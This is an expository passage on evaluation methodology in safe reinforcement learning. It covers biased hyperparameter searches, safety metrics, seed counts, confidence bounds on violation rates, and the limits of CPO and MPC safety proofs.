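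Putting all the methods in one program does not guarantee equal tuning either. In *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) coded four existing safety methods and their own new method, USL, on top of the same basic algorithm. USL performed best overall. On a task in which a four-legged robot must obey a speed limit, USL exceeded the limit in 0.6% of time steps, compared with 27% for the ordinary Lagrangian method.

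The common code makes this a much better comparison than one between unrelated programs. But Zhang and colleagues found that the Lagrangian methods were very sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate, and that raising it could ruin their performance. USL's main setting, a fixed penalty, made little difference once it was large enough. A reader can't tell how much of the 27% a more careful search would have removed. Still, a method that works without such a search has a practical advantage, which may be a better argument for USL than its lead in the results table.

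### Fifty settings against one

A new method that is no better than its rival will look better if its developers try more settings for it. Suppose methods A and B are identical, and their average number of violations per episode is normally distributed across settings, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. The researchers who propose A try one random setting for B, so B's expected result is 20 violations per episode. They try 50 settings for A and report the best.

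The best of n random settings lies, on average, c_n standard deviations from the mean, where

c_n = ∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx.

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of its area to the left of x. The formula multiplies each value x by the chance that one of the n settings has that value and the other n − 1 do worse. Fewer violations are better, so the expected result is 20 − 4c_n.

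| Settings tried | c_n | Expected violations with the best setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 15.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 13.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.0 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 9.0 |

The best of 50 settings lies 2.25 standard deviations from the mean, so A appears to cut violations by 45% compared with B, even though the two methods are identical. Trying ten settings for B would shrink this false improvement to about 20%, so even a modest search for the baseline removes most of the bias.

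Real results rarely follow a bell curve, and a baseline's default setting is usually better than a random one because somebody has tuned it for another task. The example shows how the bias arises but doesn't estimate its size in a typical paper.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, use a method that needs no bell curve. Authors who have tested N settings can calculate how well they would have done, on average, with a smaller search. They sort the results from worst to best as V₁ to V_N. The expected best of b settings drawn at random is then

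Σ Vᵢ · [(i/N)ᵇ − ((i − 1)/N)ᵇ],

where the bracket is the chance that result i is the best of the b draws. Suppose four settings gave 30, 15, 10 and 5 violations. For two draws, the chances are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the expected best is 10 violations. With one draw it is 15. An author who reports only the 5 has hidden how much depends on the search.

They applied the method to published results for a simulated one-legged robot. The original researchers had tried 30 settings for an algorithm called CQL, which reached a reward of 2,832. They had tried only three for behavioural cloning, which copies the actions in the recorded data, and it reached 2,179, so CQL seemed 30% better. With three settings each, the expected rewards were 2,072 for CQL and 2,179 for behavioural cloning. CQL may still be the better choice for someone who can run 30 trials, but nobody knows what behavioural cloning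 would have achieved with 30.

### Separating the search from the final test

Part of A's false lead would remain if the authors trained it again, because some settings really are better than others. The rest comes from luck that will not repeat, since a setting can win the search when its training runs happen to go well.

Let a² be the variance of the settings' true averages and b² the variance due to luck in the runs, so that s² = a² + b². In the bell-curve example, the share of the improvement that survives a new set of runs is

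a² / (a² + b²).

Suppose settings and luck each account for half of the variance. A's winning setting seems to have 11 violations, 9 fewer than the mean, but on new seeds the authors should expect 15.5, only 4.5 fewer. If they report results on the same seeds they used to choose the setting, they will publish 11.

Patterson and colleagues call this maximization bias and describe a two-stage procedure that avoids it. Researchers first run every setting with several seeds and pick the setting with the best average. They then train that setting again with new seeds, usually many more than before, and report only the new results. In the example, they would report about 15.5.

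The procedure has two drawbacks. It throws away all the runs from the first stage, and the researchers may pick the wrong setting. If they then train it with 100 new seeds, they will get a precise estimate for a setting that isn't the best one. Patterson and colleagues still consider the procedure a reasonable place to start, and much better than tuning by hand or in a single stage.

They also propose a way to measure the uncertainty in the choice. Repeating the whole search 100 times would show how much the winner's score varies, but few laboratories could do that much training. Instead, researchers can run each setting, say, ten times, then draw ten results at random from those ten, allowing repeats. They average the draws for each setting, record the best average, and repeat the drawing many times. With 50 settings, this takes 500 training runs instead of 50,000.

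Resampling gives a useful picture of the spread in scores, but it does not remove the optimism, because the winner's score still comes from the same results that made it the winner. On average, the best resampled score can't be worse than the best score in the original data, which was already too good. Researchers still need to run new seeds to get the main score they report.

Neither procedure corrects for unequal searches. In the example, two-stage tuning would raise A's result from 11 to 15.5, but B's, with its single random setting, would stay at 20. A paper could follow the procedure correctly and still report a 22% improvement over an identical method.

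Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) showed in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* that luck on the tuning seeds can be a large problem. They used several automatic search programs to tune PPO on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum that the controller has to swing upwards. One program, DEHB, starts many settings on short training runs and continues only with the promising ones. Using a single seed, it found settings that scored 71 on average, where lower is better, but the same settings scored 341 on new seeds.

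More tuning seeds did not reliably solve the problem. With five, DEHB's settings scored 79 during the search and 465 on new seeds. A plain random search with three seeds scored 88 during the search and 99 on new seeds, a far better result on the new ones. DEHB found the best scores during the search but had some of the worst on new seeds. Eimer and colleagues warn that authors who report their own method on its tuning seeds and the baselines on new ones can easily reach the wrong conclusion. Few authors report which seeds they used for tuning, so readers usually can't check.

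### What a fair search costs

A proper search for every baseline takes too much computing time if researchers use the traditional approach of trying every combination of a few values for each hyperparameter. Three values for each of seven hyperparameters make 2,187 combinations. Many researchers therefore tune only two or three hyperparameters and leave the others unchanged.

Eimer and colleagues varied the hyperparameters of PPO and two other algorithms one at a time on a range of tasks. The worst value performed about as well as the best in only 7 of 126 cases. One or two hyperparameters usually mattered most on a given task, but these differed from task to task, so researchers can't know in advance which to leave out.

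Automatic search makes the problem manageable. One algorithm's inventors had used 810 training runs to tune it for a set of video-game tasks. On three of these games, the automatic search method DEHB found settings that ranked slightly better on average with 64 runs, and even with 16. Researchers with the resources to develop a new algorithm can usually manage 16 tuning runs for each baseline.

The study by Omi and colleagues is the largest on this question. They trained 162,864 policies with ten offline algorithms on 114 datasets, using up to 200 settings for most combinations of algorithm and dataset. The work took almost a million GPU hours.

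Tuning changed the ranking as well as the scores. Across 49 datasets, the algorithm BCQ ranked above IQL with settings based on the original papers, but below it after tuning. Behavioural cloning had often come near the bottom in an earlier comparison. After tuning, it ranked around the middle on robot-control tasks, and a version that copies only the better recordings came first on video games.

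Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of the combinations examined. Running a badly chosen setting with ten seeds instead of five therefore reduces only the smaller source of error. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal, which suggests that extra seeds become worthwhile once a search has found good settings.

On robot-control tasks, most of the improvement in scores came within the first 25 to 50 settings tried, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A team that only wants a good controller can therefore stop searching earlier than one that wants to claim its algorithm is better than another. By this standard, the two step sizes that Achiam and colleagues tried for their Lagrangian baseline were far too few, though the number needed for safe RL may differ.

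Patterson and colleagues recommend, as a minimum, testing every algorithm with the same number of hyperparameter settings. If one algorithm has a single hyperparameter and another has two, six values for the first match a three-by-two grid for the second. This is still only roughly fair, because six values cover one hyperparameter quite well, while a three-by-two grid leaves large gaps and puts the more complicated algorithm at a disadvantage. When that algorithm is the authors' own, the disadvantage is useful because it works against the bias they probably have. Patterson and colleagues even suggest handicapping one's own method on purpose, since the result is more convincing if it still wins.

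They also point out that a typical paper makes two claims that need very different amounts of evidence. Showing that the new method can keep a robot within its limits requires finding one setting that works, while showing that the old method can't requires ruling out every reasonable setting. A fair experiment would therefore require more effort on the baseline than on the new method, but most authors have reason to do the opposite. One solution is to test the baseline, using its inventors' settings, on a task where they have already shown that it works well.

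### Violations during the search

The tuning described so far takes only computing time. Tuning on a physical plant also requires running the plant with each setting, and a bad setting can damage it.

Safety papers that count violations during training normally count only those in the runs they report. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use the same cost per training step as Ray and colleagues. This measure leaves out the runs used to choose the settings. The omission is harmless in a simulator, but it becomes a problem when a reader takes the figure as the number of violations to expect from training on a real machine.

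Suppose two methods learn directly on a physical quadrotor. Method A commits 200 violations during training and method B commits 500, so a paper could report that A makes learning 60% safer. But A only works this well after a search through 40 settings, while B works with its default. Even if A's other settings were no worse than the winning one, finding it would take 40 × 200 = 8,000 violations, 16 times as many as B needs. In general, if v is the number of violations per run and k is the number of runs needed, including the search, A is safer only if

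k_A v_A < k_B v_B.

A causes 200 violations per run and B causes 500, so A can have at most two runs for each of B's without causing more violations overall. A's real total would probably exceed 8,000, because the settings rejected in a search for safe behaviour tend to be those with the most violations.

Researchers who have to tune on a real plant may therefore prefer a method that works across a wide range of settings, even if its best result is slightly worse. A paper that reports only the best result does not help them choose. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's calculation would help, because it shows the expected result for any number of trials. They measure the size of a search by the number of policies tried in the real environment. On the one-legged robot, behavioural cloning was the best choice for anyone who could try no more than four policies.

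Often, even four hyperparameter settings are too many to test. Patterson and colleagues give the example of a data centre's cooling system, whose operator may be unable to test even a handful. They suggest learning a simulator from the plant's recorded data and tuning in it, though they add that accurate simulators are hard to learn this way. Another option is to tune on several related simulated plants and use the resulting settings on the real one.

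Omi and colleagues tested a simple version of the second idea. For each algorithm, they took the best 10% of settings from many tasks and used the middle value of each hyperparameter as a new default. On tasks not used to choose it, the new default scored 0.70, compared with 0.47 for the library's default and 0.93 for full tuning. It therefore gave half the benefit of tuning without any trials on the new task. The same may not hold for violations, since a setting that achieves half of the possible gain in reward could still be dangerous.

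If authors train a policy entirely in simulation and claim only that the finished policy is safe, violations during the search for settings don't count against them. If they claim that their method can learn safely on a real machine, they should either fix all the settings before training starts on the test plant or count every violation from the search.

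## How safety is measured, and how much a few runs can show

Safe RL papers usually measure safety by average cost, and a limit on that average allows some very bad episodes. In episodes of 1,000 steps, a policy could have no unsafe steps 95% of the time and 500 in each of the remaining episodes. Its average cost would be 25, which meets the usual limit, even though the robot would spend half of each bad episode in danger.

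A limit on average cost guarantees little about individual episodes. Cost can't be negative, so by Markov's inequality, if the average is at most d, the share of episodes that cost c or more is at most d/c. (If the share were any larger, those episodes alone would push the average above d.) With d = 25, up to a quarter of all episodes can cost 100 or more. For c = 1 the bound is 25, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1. If each unsafe step costs 1, a designer would have to set the limit at 0.01 to guarantee that at most 1% of episodes contain an unsafe step.

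In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) say that most cost distributions in safe RL have a heavy tail, meaning that a few episodes have far higher costs than the rest. They attribute this to the fact that one violation often leads to others. For example, a robot that has just hit an obstacle is probably still close to it, so it may hit it again.

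For example, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) compares PPO-Lagrangian with a version that earns a bonus when images from MetaDrive, a driving simulator, match text descriptions of safe driving. The table gives the results for medium traffic, with a cost limit of 25.

| Method | Average cost | Episodes above 25 | Episodes above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 176.4 | 32.8% | 26.0% |
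| PPO-Lagrangian with image bonus | 129.9 | 36.0% | 28.0% |

The bonus reduced the average cost by 26% but slightly increased the share of bad episodes. Results varied so much between training runs that the table doesn't show that either method is safer, but an author who chose the measure after seeing the results could have reported a large improvement. The averages also give a poor idea of a typical episode, since PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in two thirds of its episodes even though its average cost was seven times the limit.

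### Counting episodes without a violation

A simple alternative is to measure the share of episodes in which nothing went wrong. *SB-TRPO* calls this share the safety probability and reports it for its new method and ten others. The table shows some results for the hardest version of the Goal task with the point robot. PCPO and C-TRPO are variants of CPO.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes without a violation |
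|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.1 | 17 | 79% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 34% |
| PCPO | −1.6 | 18 | 81% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |

PPO-Lagrangian was fully safe in only 47% of episodes. SB-TRPO's average cost of 18 would meet the usual limit of 25, yet almost a third of its episodes included a violation.

SB-TRPO and PCPO had the same average cost of 18, but SB-TRPO had violations in 32% of its episodes and PCPO in 19%. PCPO's unsafe episodes must have been worse, with an average cost of about 95 (18/0.19), compared with 56 for SB-TRPO. PCPO would be the safer choice if a single contact could injure someone, but the two are equally bad if the damage builds up with every unsafe step.

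The share of safe episodes is also a poor guide by itself, since idle robots do well on it. C-TRPO had the highest share and the lowest reward. *SB-TRPO* therefore also reports a "safe reward", which counts the reward as zero in any episode with a violation. The idea is sensible, but when rewards are negative, a violation improves the score. CPO, for example, had an average reward of −1.5 on this task but a safe reward of −1.3.

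These figures come from the inventors of a rival method, who set the cost limit of every older algorithm to zero and otherwise used a library's default settings. A limit of zero fits their goal of avoiding all violations, but the cost can never fall below it. The multiplier in a Lagrangian method can therefore rise but never fall, and the result depends heavily on its starting value. So the 47% doesn't show how often PPO-Lagrangian is safe with an ordinary limit.

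The same researchers retested four of the rival methods, though not PPO-Lagrangian, with a cost limit of 15. On the Goal task, C-TRPO's safe reward rose from −2.2 to 1.2, while its share of safe episodes fell from 88% to 66%. These results are close to SB-TRPO's 1.6 and 68%, so the limit of zero explains much of C-TRPO's earlier poor performance. On a task in which a swimming robot must obey a speed limit, raising the cost limit reduced CPO's share of safe episodes from 99% to 0.1%. CPO had apparently learned to incur some cost in almost every episode, which a limit on average cost permits.

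### Long violations, short episodes and idle robots

Two policies can both take ten unsafe steps per episode but spread them differently. A drone that leaves its permitted area for one step on ten occasions is probably in less danger than one that stays outside for ten steps in a row. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure of this difference for use during training. They divide the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length. If the algorithm collects several episodes before it updates the policy, they keep only the largest value. They then split training into thirds and average the worst 10% of the values in each third.

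They tried the measure on a small simulated task in which the program steers a point as close as possible to the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden zone. On the hardest version, CPO and WCSAC, a cautious variant of SAC, had the same cost per training step, 0.11. But in the last third of training, the new measure was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC. Episodes had up to 50 steps, so in the worst batches CPO's longest violation lasted about 10 steps and WCSAC's about 25. WCSAC had the higher value although the calculation favoured it. It collected one episode per batch while CPO collected ten, and the largest of ten values is usually higher than a single value.

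But an unsafe policy can also score well on this measure. TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.19 on the same task, slightly better than CPO, because it had learned to take the shortest route, straight through the forbidden zone. Its final policy had an average cost of 9, well above the limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measure together with the cost. They used only three seeds, so small differences in their results mean little.

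Dividing by the episode's length keeps short episodes from looking safe merely because they leave less time for costs to add up. On a task with a one-legged robot, the episode ends as soon as the robot falls over, so a robot that soon falls has little time to break the speed limit. Early in training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB, another variant of SAC, but its episodes were also much shorter. By the new measure, TRPO-Lagrangian was more dangerous, at 0.85 compared with 0.76 for SAC-LB.

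A robot that barely moves can also look safe. Tetteh and Fleming tested policies on a simulated racetrack with seven stages, and in 1,000 test episodes no policy completed a single stage. Across six methods, the correlation between average cost and distance travelled was 0.98, mainly because the two methods that drove furthest also hit far more barriers. In MetaDrive's heaviest traffic, 29% of the episodes with the image bonus had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5% for plain PPO-Lagrangian. Part of the apparent gain in safety may therefore have come from cars that did very little.

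### A ranking at one cost limit

Even with a good measure, the ranking of two methods can depend on the cost limit. Spoor and colleagues studied this for Lagrangian methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four, a point robot navigates around obstacles, and in the other four, a walking or running robot must obey a speed limit.

They first trained ten policies at each of 25 fixed multiplier values between 0.1 and 10, then plotted average reward against average cost for each value to get a trade-off curve. At two cost limits per task, they then compared three ways of setting the multiplier: a fixed value taken from the curve, the ordinary update and the PID update. With eight tasks and ten seeds per setting, this came to 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 training runs.

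The shape of the curve matters for a mathematical reason. Let R(C) be the highest reward available at an average cost of C. With a fixed multiplier λ, a Lagrangian method maximises R(C) − λC, and setting the derivative to zero gives

R′(C) = λ.

The policy therefore ends up where the slope of the curve equals the multiplier. Differentiating again gives

dC/dλ = 1/R″(C).

Where the curve is almost straight, R″ is close to zero, and a tiny change in the multiplier moves the cost a long way. Where the curve bends sharply, the cost hardly moves. An update rule can therefore face an easy problem at one limit and a hard one at another, even on the same task. (Spoor and colleagues rescale reward and cost during training, so their multipliers are not literally slopes, but the same reasoning applies.)

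The measured curves differed a lot between tasks. On the Circle task, reward rose steeply up to a cost of about 20 and was nearly flat after that, so a robot with a limit of 25 lost very little reward. On the one-legged robot's speed task, the curve was steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to 300, and then steep again.

The table shows the results of the two automatic updates on the navigation tasks. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost.

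| Task | Ordinary, limit 10 | PID, limit 10 | Ordinary, limit 25 | PID, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Goal | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| Button | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6 | 5.6 / 26.7 | 5.4 / 24.9 |
| Push | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 10.7 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 |

The winner here is the method with the most reward among those that meet the limit. By this rule, the ordinary update beat PID on all four tasks at a limit of 10. At a limit of 25, PID won on three tasks, and neither method met the limit on the fourth. Researchers who tested only at 10 would therefore have recommended the opposite method from those who tested only at 25. Across all 16 combinations of task and limit, the ordinary update won seven, PID six and the fixed multiplier two, and no method met the limit in the remaining one.

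The errors can be large. On the Goal task with a limit of 10, the PID version had an average cost of 27.5, almost three times the limit. It also earned more than three times as much reward as the ordinary update, so a reader who looked only at reward would have preferred it. Raising the limit to 25 hardly changed its behaviour.

This result probably reflects the settings more than PID control itself. Spoor and colleagues used a single set of gains, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and K_D at zero. By their formulas, exceeding the limit by 17.5 adds less than 0.002 to the integral term at each update, but 0.61 to the ordinary multiplier. With 1,750 updates in a run, the PID multiplier may still have been rising when training ended. In experiments by Stooke and colleagues, a K_I of 0.0001 was at the bottom of the range that worked well. The comparison in *SB-TRPO* used a K_I 100 times as large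 as that of Spoor and colleagues, and a K_P 1,000 times as large.

Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one setting. Their results are good evidence that a ranking can change with the cost limit, but weak evidence about whether the PID update is worth using.

Training runs also differ widely, which the averages don't show. On the Button task with a limit of 25, PID performed best with an average cost of 24.9, but the standard deviation across its ten runs was 8.4. If the costs were spread evenly around the average, about half of the runs would have produced a policy that broke the limit. Someone who trains and deploys a single policy gets the result of one run, not the average of ten. Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility of training with a stricter limit than the one that matters, to leave a margin for this variation.

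They recommend testing at several limits and suggest values for each task, such as 15 and 40 for Goal. This need not take many runs. Comparing three methods at two limits on eight tasks took only 480 of their 2,480 runs, and the other 2,000 were for the trade-off curves.

### What a handful of seeds can show

Henderson, Islam and colleagues made the problem of too few seeds widely known with *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). In one experiment, they trained the same algorithm ten times with the same hyperparameters and different seeds, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep RL paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, as had their own paper.

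There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so one striking split shows that this can happen, not how often it does. A confidence interval gives a better idea of the typical uncertainty. If n training runs have an average of x̄ and a standard deviation of s, the usual 95% interval is

x̄ ± t · s/√n,

where t corrects for having estimated s from only a few runs. The interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average with three seeds, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. PPO-Lagrangian's safety probability of 47% had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points across five seeds, so the interval runs from about 31% to 63%.

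With three seeds per method, even a perfect result is barely convincing. Suppose all three runs of the new method are safer than all three runs of the old one. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs belong to the new method, so if the methods were identical, this result would occur by chance one time in 20. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this good by chance, therefore can't fall below 0.05. Tetteh and Fleming give this as a reason why the tests of their method's individual components can't establish an effect. With five seeds per method, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 252, or about 0.004.

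In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues reanalysed published comparisons on a set of Atari video games and found that several widely cited improvements disappeared or reversed once they accounted for statistical uncertainty, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). They recommended reporting intervals obtained by resampling the runs, and replacing the ordinary average with the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of runs.

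The interquartile mean is a reasonable summary of reward, because a single lucky run can't distort it. For safety, it can leave out the runs with the most violations, which are the ones that matter. Suppose six of eight trained policies break a constraint in 1% of episodes, one does so in 30% and one in 40%. The mean is 9.5%, but the interquartile mean, which drops the two highest and two lowest runs, is 1%. Authors who use it for violations should at least report the worst run as well.

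### The same settings, trained twice

Tetteh and Fleming measured this uncertainty more directly, partly by accident. They had planned a second set of MetaDrive runs to test a different way of calculating the image bonus, but the change never took effect in that simulator, so they had two independent sets of runs with the same configuration. The table gives the share of episodes with a cost above 100, which they call the catastrophe rate, with the number of training runs in brackets.

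| Traffic | PPO-Lagrangian | Image bonus, first set | Image bonus, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 14.0% (3) | 32.7% (3) | 25.2% (5) |
| Medium | 26.0% (5) | 28.0% (5) | 21.2% (5) |
| Heavy | 31.6% (10) | 19.4% (10) | 27.6% (5) |

The two sets differ by 7 to 8 percentage points at every level, although the method was the same. In medium traffic, the image bonus looks slightly harmful in the first set and helpful in the second. In heavy traffic, the paper's main result is a reduction of 12.2 points, but the second set would have given only 4.0. Pooling all 15 runs gives a catastrophe rate of 22.1% and a reduction of 9.5 points.

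Tetteh and Fleming still consider the improvement in heavy traffic detectable, because the 95% interval for the main comparison runs from 3.2 to 21.8 points and so excludes zero. They describe the size of the improvement as imprecise, which seems fair. They also published a repeat that weakens their main result, which few researchers do when the method is their own.

Using the same seed did not guarantee the same outcome either. Two sets of policies were trained on the racetrack with identical settings and the same five seeds. With one of these seeds, the average cost over the last ten rounds of training was 32.6 in the first set, above the limit of 25, and 12.1 in the second. Even with a fixed seed, other things can vary, such as the order in which a graphics processor adds up numbers. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examined sources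 of this kind of variation one at a time. Small differences early in training can grow, because a slightly different policy collects different experience.

### How many clean episodes are enough

Some papers report no violations, which makes the usual error bars useless. If every episode has a cost of zero, the standard deviation is also zero, and the formula above gives an interval of zero width, which would mean that the policy could never fail.

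A better limit comes from asking how high the true violation rate could be without making the clean result too surprising. Suppose each episode has the same probability p of a violation, independently of the others. The probability of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

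p ≈ 3/n.

| Episodes without a violation | 95% upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Twenty clean episodes are therefore compatible with a policy that fails in one episode out of seven. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, researchers need about 30,000 episodes without a violation. If they see one violation in n episodes, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, and they need roughly 47,000 episodes to support the same claim.

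Published tests are much smaller. Tetteh and Fleming ran 50 test episodes for each MetaDrive policy, and Eckel and colleagues ran 100 on their small tasks and ten on the larger ones. These numbers are enough to compare policies that fail in a quarter of their episodes, as many in these studies did, but not to show that failures are rare.

Researchers who use a simulator have little excuse for such small tests. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, 30,000 episodes take 30 million steps, slightly fewer than Spoor and colleagues used to train each policy. Running 30,000 trials on a physical robot is usually infeasible.

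The episodes also have to be independent. If both the simulator and the policy are deterministic, 1,000 runs from the same starting position produce 1,000 identical episodes. The starting positions and surroundings should vary as much as they will in use. Tetteh and Fleming found that all their MetaDrive test scenarios came from the training pool, so even a perfect score would have shown nothing about unfamiliar roads.

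### Many episodes or many training runs

If a laboratory trains one policy and runs it for 30,000 episodes without a safety violation, that is good evidence that the policy is safe in that simulator. It does not show that the training method is safe, because another training run might produce a much worse policy.

Episodes from one policy are related in the same way as training runs on one plant. Extra episodes reduce the uncertainty from variation between episodes, but not from differences between policies. Tetteh and Fleming tested ten PPO-Lagrangian policies in heavy MetaDrive traffic for 50 episodes each, and the policies' catastrophe rates ranged from 14% to 60%. If the 500 episodes were independent, the standard error of the overall rate would be 2.1 percentage points. Calculated from the ten policies, it is 4.1 points, so the 500 episodes are only about as informative as 130 independent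 ones. Running a million episodes with each of the same ten policies would reduce the standard error only to about 3.5 points, whereas training 40 policies instead of ten would halve it.

Tetteh and Fleming correctly calculated their intervals by resampling whole training runs rather than single episodes. Pooling all episodes and treating them as independent makes the intervals too narrow. No interval corrects for choosing a method's settings on the seeds used in the final test.

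The 3/n rule also applies to training runs, but the results are much less reassuring. Suppose researchers train five policies, test each one exhaustively and find all five safe. The approximation is too rough for n = 5, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45%. This means that nearly half of all training runs could produce an unsafe policy, and five safe ones in a row would still not be surprising at the usual 5% level. The limit is 26% with ten runs, and getting it below 5% would take 59 runs.

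How many training runs a paper needs therefore depends on its claim. An engineer about to install one policy should test that policy in as many varied episodes as possible. How often training fails matters less, because the engineer can discard a bad policy. A claim that a method produces safe policies is about training runs that nobody has done yet, so it needs many seeds to support it. If the policy keeps learning after installation, the engineer can't discard bad runs in advance, and testing a single policy well is no longer enough.

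## What a proof of safety leaves to be tested

Researchers may need tens of thousands of test episodes to show that a policy rarely fails, but they need none to prove a theorem. A theorem might state that a controller keeps the plant in a safe set from every starting point in that set and under every disturbance up to a given size. Such a theorem covers infinitely many cases, including combinations of events that nobody would have thought to test. Much work in learning-based control relies on theorems of this kind and uses simulations only to illustrate them. If the proof is correct, testing the cases it covers adds little.

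But the physical plant may violate the theorem's assumptions, and the program that researchers run often differs from the algorithm in the proof.

### A guarantee that survives in the code

The guarantee of tube-based MPC, which Brunke and colleagues describe, can also hold for the program that implements it, for example. The planner ignores disturbances, and a second, simple controller steers the plant back towards the plan. The "tube" is the set of all deviations that disturbances can still cause, and the planner keeps the plan far enough from every limit that none of these deviations would cross it.

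Suppose a vehicle must stop short of a wall at 5 m, and disturbances push it by at most 0.1 m per step. The simple controller removes half of any deviation at each step, so the deviation e follows

new e = 0.5 e + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1.

If e starts at zero, it never exceeds 0.2 m, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. A plan that stays below 4.8 m therefore keeps the vehicle off the wall. For a linear plant, the program can do the same calculation as the proof. The guarantee holds as long as the solver finishes in time and each plan ends in a state from which a simple controller can keep the vehicle safe.

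The 0.1 m bound on disturbances is still an assumption. If gusts push the vehicle by 0.15 m, the deviation can reach 0.3 m and the vehicle can hit the wall. A simulator that only draws disturbances between −0.1 and 0.1 m can expose programming errors and show how cautious the controller is, but it can't test whether real disturbances stay within that range.

Assumptions about measurement raise the same problem. Brunke and colleagues assume throughout their review that the controller can measure the plant's state, and they do not cover how to estimate it. If a position sensor is off by 0.3 m, a vehicle that appears to be at 4.8 m may already have hit the wall.

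Many proofs also need a Lipschitz constant, a known limit on how quickly the plant's behaviour changes from one state to the next. Data can show that an assumed constant is too small, but not that it is large enough, since the behaviour may change more steeply between two measurements. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give the example of a car that learns the height of a bumpy road from measurements with a gap in the middle. If the assumptions about the road's shape are wrong, the learned model can be wrong in the gap even where its estimated uncertainty is low.

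### What CPO's bound covers

The best-known guarantee in safe RL is a bound on how far one update of CPO can exceed the cost limit d. Achiam and colleagues proved that the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

Here δ limits how far an update can move the policy, and γ is the discount factor, which gives less weight to later costs. The term ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, when the new policy chooses a single action and the old policy then takes over again.

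With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows the policy to exceed the limit by 140. But if an unsafe step costs 1, a policy that is unsafe at every step has a discounted cost of only 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound is correct but rules out nothing. Smaller updates would tighten it. Achiam and colleagues derived an update that never exceeds the limit, but they replaced it with CPO because the safer update's steps would be too small in practice.

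The program departs further from the theory by replacing the cost constraint with a linear approximation, which can underestimate the cost of a new policy. A line search then shortens the step until the estimated cost is within the limit. This corrects much of the approximation error, but the estimate comes from a limited batch of episodes. Suppose the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 20 and a batch contains 16 episodes. The standard error is then 5, and a policy with a true cost of 28 will seem to be within a limit of 25 in about 27% of batches.

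When no nearby policy seems to meet the limit, the program takes a recovery step, which is meant only to reduce the cost, regardless of reward. The bound doesn't cover this step, because the proof assumes that each update satisfies the constraint in CPO's optimisation problem. Recovery may take several updates, during which the policy can remain unsafe.

CPO's large violations on Safety Gym therefore don't contradict the theorem. The theorem doesn't apply to the program that produced them, and even the exact algorithm could have exceeded the limit by a wide margin.

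### Approximations in Gaussian-process MPC

GP-MPC, the mixed controller that did well in Yuan and colleagues' tests, predicts the plant's next state with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also gives a standard deviation for each prediction. *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (2017) sets out the usual chance constraint, which requires each predicted state to be safe with at least a chosen probability p. To solve the problem quickly, researchers replace this constraint with a safety margin, requiring the average prediction to stay at least α standard deviations from the limit.

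If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution, α is 1.64 for p = 95%. *Zero-Order Optimization for Gaussian Process-based Model Predictive Control* (2022) also gives a value that works for any distribution, √(p/(1 − p)), which is 4.36. With a standard deviation of 10 cm, a drone would have to stay 16 cm from a wall in the first case and 44 cm in the second. *Real-Time Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses the smaller margin, but a nonlinear plant generally turns a normal distribution into a non-normal one after one step.

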